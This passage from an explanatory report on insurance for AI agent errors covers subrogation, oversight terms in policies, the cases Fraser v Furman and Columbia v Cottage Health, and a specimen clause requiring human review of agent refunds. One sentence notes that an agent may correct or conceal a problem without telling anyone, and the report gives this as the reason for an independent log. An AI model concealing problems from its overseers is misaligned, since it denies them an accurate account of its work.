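An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the insured's rights against anyone else responsible, which is called subrogation. If the bookkeeping firm's insurer pays £85,000, it can sue the agent's developer in the firm's name, for example for breaking a promise that the agent would verify new bank details.

The insurer has only the rights the firm had against the developer. Suppose the firm pays £200 a month for the agent and its contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees. The insurer can then recover at most £2,400, which is less than 3% of what it paid and probably less than the lawsuit would cost. If the developer also supplied the agent "as is", it may not have broken any promise the insurer could sue over. An English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but many developers'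 contracts are governed by American law, which generally enforces such limits between businesses.

An insurer is more likely to recover money from the developer if the developer was also liable to the victim. If the food factory's customers could have sued the developer over a defective product, the factory's insurer may be able to claim a contribution from the developer, unless the factory's contract with the developer rules this out. The bookkeeping firm's clients would find it harder to sue the developer because they lost only money.

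The firm's agreements with the AI developer can reduce its insurance cover. Some supply contracts make the customer waive its insurer's right to sue the developer, and not every policy permits that. If the firm accepts a refund from the developer after a loss in return for dropping all claims, the insurer could reduce its payment or refuse it. The contract may also require the firm to compensate the developer for other people's claims. Many liability policies exclude obligations that a business took on only by contract, so the firm might have to pay those itself.

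An insurer could in theory also pursue the employee who was supposed to catch the error. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver carelessly injured his father, who was working with him. The employer's insurer paid the father and then recovered the money from the driver. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted deliberately. A clerk who approves an agent's payments is still safer if the firm's policy covers employees, because an insurer generally cannot sue someone it insures.

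Morgan Lewis recommends comparing the developer's and the deployer's obligations to pay with the control each actually has over credentials, settings, monitoring and incident response. If only the developer can see the agent's full logs or install an update, the deployer has a good argument for raising the developer's liability limit for faults in those areas. Few small deployers can win that change, so the deployer's insurer will often bear the cost of the developer's mistakes. The insurer can recover that cost only through the premium, but it can try to avoid it by requiring the deployer to watch the agent more closely.

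## Writing an oversight requirement into a policy

If a deployer doesn't supervise its AI agent as the policy requires, the insurer can refuse all or part of a claim, or pay only up to a lower cap. It can also charge less to firms that supervise well. A firm that rushes an approval could lose a small discount under one policy and all its cover under another, so the form of the requirement deserves as much attention as the standard it sets.

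### What insurers require now

No insurer appears to have published a policy that makes human review of an AI agent's actions a condition of cover. Hopkins listed conditions among the ways insurers could respond to AI in his presentation to the Lloyd's market, but the only operative term he showed was an absolute exclusion. Andrews reports in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that Panos Leledakis, chief executive of the IFA Academy, is starting to see insurers look for a human in the loop when AI helps write to clients. Leledakis could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive factor in underwriting. His account is one practitioner's impression and covers messages to clients, not payments or deletions.

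A firm can face an oversight requirement even if its policy does not contain one. Crawford's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that insurers may argue that a professional who relied on unverified AI output without any supervision never rendered a "professional service", which is what a professional liability policy covers. IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* quotes a similar view, that existing policies will cover AI use "where human oversight, review and protocols are in place".

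The argument would also deny cover to a lawyer who files a trainee's research unread, but that lawyer has practised law badly, which is what the policy is meant to cover. To avoid paying for a lawsuit over this, a firm can ask its insurer to add a sentence confirming that work an AI agent does for clients is a professional service whether or not anyone reviewed it.

### Six forms of oversight term

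A warranty is the insured's promise that something is true or will stay true, for example that a person approves every refund above $200. A condition precedent is a term the insured must satisfy before the insurer has to pay. If the insured breaches it, the insurer can refuse the claim, but the policy continues and later claims may still succeed, as Pinsent Masons explains. Calling a term a condition precedent helps the insurer but does not guarantee that a court will treat it as one. If the court treats it as an ordinary condition, the insurer has to pay the claim and can only seek damages for the breach, which are usually small.

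An exclusion for unreviewed actions removes coverage only for the losses those actions cause, so it is much narrower than the AI exclusions already on the market. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI, and notes that businesses can often negotiate such terms at renewal. A firm that receives this wording could propose an exclusion for unreviewed payments instead.

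Another form is a sublimit, which insurers already use for AI, though not for poor oversight in particular. The Stack gives the example of a $5 million errors and omissions policy with a $25,000 sublimit for AI, and reports that QBE covers fines under the EU AI Act up to 2.5% of the policy's limit. On a $5 million policy, that would be $125,000.

A premium credit lowers the premium in return for oversight but does not affect claims. Weil and colleagues compare it to the discounts car insurers offer for safe driving. The last form is a general duty to take reasonable precautions, which many liability policies already contain.

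| Form | Who must prove what | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The insurer proves the breach | Cover for losses between the breach and its remedy |
| Condition precedent | In England, usually the insurer proves the breach; in some American states, the insured proves compliance | The whole claim |
| Exclusion for unreviewed actions | The insurer proves that the exclusion applies; the insured often has to prove any exception to it | The losses from those actions |
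| Sublimit | The insurer proves that the lower cap applies | Anything above the cap |
| Premium credit | The insured shows that it qualifies | The discount |
| Reasonable precautions | In England, the insurer proves recklessness | The whole claim |

When the logs are poor, the burden of proof can decide a case. That burden differs even within countries. According to Mondaq's *CGU Insurance Limited v Lawless*, an insured in Victoria or New South Wales must prove that it complied with a reasonable-care condition, but an insured in Queensland or the United Kingdom does not have to.

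### "Reasonable precautions" after Fraser v Furman

English courts have made the general duty to take reasonable precautions of little use to insurers who want to require sensible oversight. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Fraser v. B. N. Furman (Productions) Ltd* (1967). An employee had an accident at a machine that the employer had carelessly left unfenced. The employer's brokers had failed to arrange its liability insurance, so the court had to decide whether an insurer would have paid. The policy would have made reasonable precautions against accidents a condition precedent.

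The court in *Fraser* held that this condition would not have defeated the claim. It read "reasonable" as reasonable between the insured and the insurer, given that the employer was buying protection against its own negligence. The insurer would have had to show recklessness, meaning that the employer itself recognised the danger and did not care whether anyone averted it. An employer that failed to see the danger was not in breach, even if a careful employer would have seen it.

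Fenchurch Law's *Reasonable precautions conditions* reports that professional liability policies almost always contain such a condition. According to Deneys, both sides in a July 2023 Australian appeal still accepted *Fraser*. Insurers do sometimes win, as in an Australian case described by Browne Jacobson in which the insured knew it was working near power lines, recognised the danger and was indifferent to it.

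Under this test, the bookkeeping firm would keep its cover if nobody there had ever thought about changed bank details. Its position would be weaker if the directors had read a report that the agent accepted new bank details without checking them and had decided to do nothing. A firm that had scheduled a repair but missed the date would fall between the two, though missing the date is closer to carelessness than to indifference.

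This term is an awkward way to improve oversight because a firm that never measures how well its reviewers work has less to fear from it than a firm that measures this and ignores the results. An insurer that wants firms to measure reviewer performance has to ask for that specifically.

### Sections 9, 10 and 11 of the Insurance Act

Under English law, a broken warranty used to end the insurer's liability from the moment of the breach, even if the insured put things right before any loss. Section 10 of the UK's *Insurance Act 2015* abolished that rule, and a breach now suspends cover until the insured remedies it. If the retailer's reviewers stop reading refunds on Wednesday and start again on Friday, the retailer loses cover for losses that happen in between, and for later losses attributable to something that happened in between.

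Under Section 9, an insurer cannot turn a business's application answers into warranties by declaring them the basis of the contract. An insurer that wants a continuing promise about oversight therefore has to write it into the policy.

Section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* applies to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The insurer cannot rely on a breach of such a term if the insured shows that the breach "could not have increased the risk of the loss which actually occurred". The Act's official notes give the example of a flooded building with the wrong lock on a window. The lock made no difference to the flood, so the insurer should pay. According to the notes, section 11 can apply to conditions precedent and exclusions as well as warranties.

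This is a hard test for the insured. The breach need not have caused the loss, so a firm cannot pass just by showing that a careful reviewer would probably have missed the error too. Even a reviewer as weak as Anthropic's testers lowers the risk a little. In *Mok Petro v Argo* (2024), the High Court suggested, without having to decide the point, that a judge should consider the effect of complying with the whole term, not just the consequences of the particular breach. That reading would make it even harder for a firm to argue that its lapse was harmless.

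Section 11 does not apply to a term that defines the risk as a whole, such as a rule that nobody may use a building commercially. Gurses (2018) treats this classification of terms as central to the debate over the section. An insurer might try to avoid section 11 by describing the policy as cover for "human-supervised agents" only. A judge could see that description as a definition of the risk or as a reworded requirement to review payments, so a buyer should ask for wording that makes clear which it is.

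Businesses can agree to terms less favourable than sections 10 and 11 give them, but consumers cannot, and nobody can contract out of section 9. The insurer must draw the less favourable term to the business's attention before the contract is made, and the term must be clear about its effect. How much the insurer must do depends on the customer, so a bookkeeper buying online should receive more explanation than a bank with a specialist broker.

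### Ambiguity and breach in American law

American courts usually read ambiguous wording in the insured's favour, although some do so less readily for a large company that helped draft it. If a policy requires only that "a person must approve" each refund and the insurer hasn't defined "approve", a court could accept a click after four seconds, because that is approval in the ordinary sense.

Courts may also be reluctant to enforce a term that leaves nothing insured. United Policyholders, a group that advises insurance customers, argues that a business might defeat even a clearly worded AI exclusion if enforcing it would remove all the cover. A business could make that argument against an exclusion for every unreviewed action in a policy sold specifically for agents that work alone.

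The consequences of a breach depend on the state. In New York, a broken warranty generally defeats a claim only if it materially increased the risk of a loss that the policy covers. Nebraska goes further by requiring that the breach exist at the time of the loss and contribute to it. Other states have no such general statute and may enforce a strict term as written. These laws mostly cover warranties and conditions, so the insurer and policyholder may argue over whether an oversight term is an exclusion instead.

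### Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health

The closest real example of such terms comes from cyber insurance. In 2013, about 32,500 patients' records held by Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group, were allegedly open to anyone on the internet for eight weeks. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, paid $4.125 million to settle the patients' class action, more than $168,000 to defend it and more than $860,000 to respond to the breach. The insurer reserved the right to recover the money from Cottage Health, and then sued to do so.

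Columbia Casualty Company's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) describes a policy that excluded losses from any failure "to continuously implement the procedures and risk controls identified in the Insured's application". The exclusion also covered related information that Cottage had given "orally or in writing", so a spoken assurance could become a security requirement. A separate clause made the same controls a condition precedent to coverage.

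Cottage had answered "yes" when asked whether it replaced factory default settings and installed security patches within 30 days. Columbia alleged that a server still had its original settings, which allowed anonymous access, and that some software was too old to have patches.

The exclusion did not apply if an employee negligently circumvented a control, or if Cottage replaced a control with one at least as effective. Columbia argued that neither exception applied because the controls had never existed. The distinction between a clerk who once skips a required check and a firm that never set up the check also works well for AI agents.

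No court ruled on these arguments in any reported decision. A federal judge dismissed the first lawsuit in July 2015 because the policy required mediation or arbitration before a lawsuit, according to Mintz's *Federal Court Dismisses (Without Prejudice) CNA's Cyber Insurance Lawsuit* (2015). Business Insurance (2015) noted that the ruling did not address the exclusion. Mediation failed in February 2016, and Columbia sued again in May, filing the complaint described above.

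The judge paused the second case because of a parallel one in state court. Columbia appealed, as Sistrunk (2017) reported in *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*, and Cottage replied that the order could not be appealed. In September 2017 Columbia was still arguing that the judge should not have paused the case (Mealey's, 2017). It is unclear from the public reports how the dispute ended, so the case does not prove that such exclusions work or fail. But it shows that a broad oversight term can leave a customer fighting its own insurer for years after a loss.

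### A specimen clause

The clause below is a narrow exclusion, written as an illustration for the online retailer's refund agent. No insurer is known to use it.

1. **Actions.** This clause applies to every refund that the Agent sends or causes another system to send.
2. **Threshold.** A Reviewer must approve a refund before it takes effect if it would bring the total paid to one customer in seven days above $200.
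3. **Reviewer.** A Reviewer is a person whom the Insured has trained to check refunds, and who may reject a refund or stop the Agent without asking permission.
4. **Information.** Before approving a refund, the Reviewer must open the order and the customer's original request. One approval covers one refund.
5. **Record.** For six years, the Insured must keep a log, which the Agent cannot change, of the Reviewer's name, the time, the documents opened and the decision. If the log for a refund is missing, the Insured must prove that the review took place.
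6. **Lapses.** This clause does not reduce cover if Reviewers followed paragraphs 2 to 4 for at least 95% of the refunds that needed approval in the calendar month of the loss.
7. **Changes.** When the Insured learns that the Agent has a new model, it must check 1,000 refunds and send the Insurer the results. Until then, the threshold is $70. The Insurer may agree in writing to accept another control in place of a Reviewer if it catches at least as many planted errors.
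8. **Effect.** The Insurer will not pay for refunds that did not comply with paragraphs 2 to 4. It must prove the breach unless paragraph 5 requires the Insured to prove the review. All other losses remain covered.

The first paragraph names refunds instead of "outputs" because the two sides could disagree about what an output is. It also covers refunds that the agent passes to another system, so delegated refunds still get reviewed. The threshold is the one the retailer chose by comparing the cost of review with the losses avoided. Adding up a week's payments to each customer catches refunds split into smaller payments.

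Paragraph 3 requires the reviewer to have the power to reject the tool's work and to stop the tool, because a reviewer without that power provides only nominal oversight. It does not mention professional qualifications, which are a poor guide to how many errors someone catches.

A minimum review time would have been simpler than paragraph 4, but a reviewer can leave a screen open for 30 seconds without reading anything, and some good reviews are quick, as Yan's experiment showed. Requiring the reviewer to open the original request, and not just the agent's summary, gives them a chance to notice that the summary is wrong. The log can prove that somebody opened a document but not that they read it, and no clause can fully solve that problem.

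The log has to be independent because an agent may correct or conceal a problem without telling anyone. Stephen Turner of DAC Beachcroft wants independent monitoring and recording of AI decisions whether the overseer is a person or another AI system. Six years matches the usual English time limit for contract claims, which include disputes with an insurer. If the log is missing, the retailer has to prove the review, because otherwise a firm with poor reviews would be better off keeping no log.

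Paragraph 6 may be the most important for the retailer. Reviewers will sometimes skip a step, and firms buy insurance partly to cover such mistakes. Columbia's policy excused employee negligence without any limit, which would be too generous here because it would also excuse a clerk who approves hundreds of refunds without checking them. A percentage separates occasional lapses from a review process that has stopped working. The parties would negotiate the figure, ideally based on the retailer's own logs.

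After a model update, the policy temporarily lowers the review threshold to $70 rather than suspending cover, because the developer decides when to release updates and the retailer may learn of one late. The retailer has a reason to finish the check quickly, since its staff must review more refunds until it does. The $70 figure suits a model that makes three times as many errors as the old one. The provision for other controls is based on the idea of equal effectiveness in Columbia's policy, but adds a way to measure it.

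### One loss under each form

Suppose the retailer has insured its own losses from the refund agent's errors, with a $25,000 deductible, and English law governs the policy. A fault makes the agent refund $300,000 to customers who were not owed it. Refunds below the approval threshold made up $180,000. The other $120,000 was 200 refunds of $600, which a clerk approved in four seconds each, or about 13 minutes in total.

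If the policy merely requires approval, the clerk's clicks may count, and the insurer pays $275,000. If they do not count, the payment depends on the form of the term:

| Form | Calculation | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Strict condition precedent | The breach defeats the claim | $0 |
| Narrow exclusion | $300,000 − $120,000 − $25,000 | $155,000 |
| $50,000 sublimit for refunds without proper review | $180,000 + $50,000 − $25,000 | $205,000 |
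| Premium credit | $300,000 − $25,000 | $275,000 |

Under the premium credit, the retailer would also lose its discount. Under a general duty to take reasonable precautions, the insurer would pay the same $275,000, or nothing if it proved recklessness, for example with an email showing that a manager had seen the four-second figure and told the clerk to carry on.

The sublimit result depends on whether the cap or the deductible is applied first, so a policy should specify the order. The table applies the cap first and then subtracts the deductible. If the policy subtracted the deductible from the $120,000 first, the remaining $95,000 would still exceed the cap, and the insurer would pay $230,000.

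Under the specimen clause, the log would show that the clerk opened no documents. If 1,000 refunds needed approval that month and the other 800 received a proper review, the retailer complied for 80% of them, below the required 95%. The exclusion would apply, and the insurer would pay $155,000. If the clerk had rushed only 40 of the 1,000, the insurer would have covered those too.

Section 11 might let the retailer recover part of its claim under the strict condition precedent. The retailer would argue that nobody had to approve the smaller refunds, so hurried approval of the large ones could not have increased the risk of losing $180,000 on the smaller ones. If the court agreed, the insurer would pay $155,000, the same as under the narrow exclusion.

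But the insurer can reasonably reply that a clerk who had read the first few large refunds might have noticed the fault and stopped the agent, preventing many of the later small ones. The retailer's argument is safest for the small refunds that went out before the first large one reached the clerk. If those came to $60,000, the retailer would recover $35,000 after the deductible. The insurer might also argue that the whole $300,000 is a single loss, and that the breach could have increased the risk of it. If the court accepted that, section 11 would not help the retailer.

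The retailer is unlikely to recover the $120,000, because it cannot show that a proper review could not have reduced the risk. A warranty would produce a similar minimum for a different reason. Under section 10, cover continues until the breach, so the $60,000 lost before the first hurried approval would stay insured unless an earlier breach had suspended cover.

### Arguments for and against oversight terms

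Precise terms can become outdated quickly. A clause that requires a person to open two documents may make little sense in a year if an automated check catches more errors than people do, as Anthropic's did for dangerous commands. But most business policies last only a year, so the two sides can revise the clause at renewal. The provision for an equally effective control covers changes during the year, but it works only if the insurer and the firm can agree on a test. Planted errors are a reasonable test where mistakes are easy to imitate, but they would be much less useful for an agent whose tasks differ every day.

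Vague terms avoid that problem but invite disputes, and the insurer is unlikely to win many of them. Under *Fraser*, an insurer in England must show that the customer was reckless, and American courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. "Appropriate human oversight" might therefore give an insurer less protection than it expects, while still giving it a reason to delay payment. Vague wording suits neither side unless they cannot describe the agent's work in advance.

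A duty to review everything would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Phil Dawson of Armilla told AFP that replacing human oversight "really challenges some of the fundamental logic of existing insurance coverage", as NDTV reported. He is right about a clause that requires approval for every action, but the specimen clause would apply to only about 12,000 of the retailer's 300,000 refunds a year, if a month with 1,000 large refunds is typical.

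Armilla itself insures the agent's performance, which avoids the question of human review. The Stack reports that Armilla's cover might pay out if an agent's error rate rose from 5% to 15% over a period, but is unlikely to cover a single incident. That suits the refund agent, which makes thousands of similar decisions, but it would have been little help to PocketOS, whose loss came from a single deletion.

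One objection is that insuring careless users gives them less reason to be careful. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recommends tying both cover and price to evidence of good governance, as cyber insurers do with minimum security requirements. The case for this is sound, but refusing a liability claim entirely may hurt the injured clients, because a small firm often cannot pay them itself. A sublimit or a narrow exclusion at least leaves them part of the insurance money.

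The deductible also preserves more of the retailer's incentive to prevent errors than the objection implies. The retailer bears the full loss from a single mistaken $600 refund, so it still gains from catching ordinary errors. Insurance mainly weakens its incentive to prevent a long run of errors totaling more than $25,000. The narrow exclusion restores that incentive because the retailer bears the $120,000 that its clerk approved without reading. The insurer still pays for most of the losses that nobody had to review.
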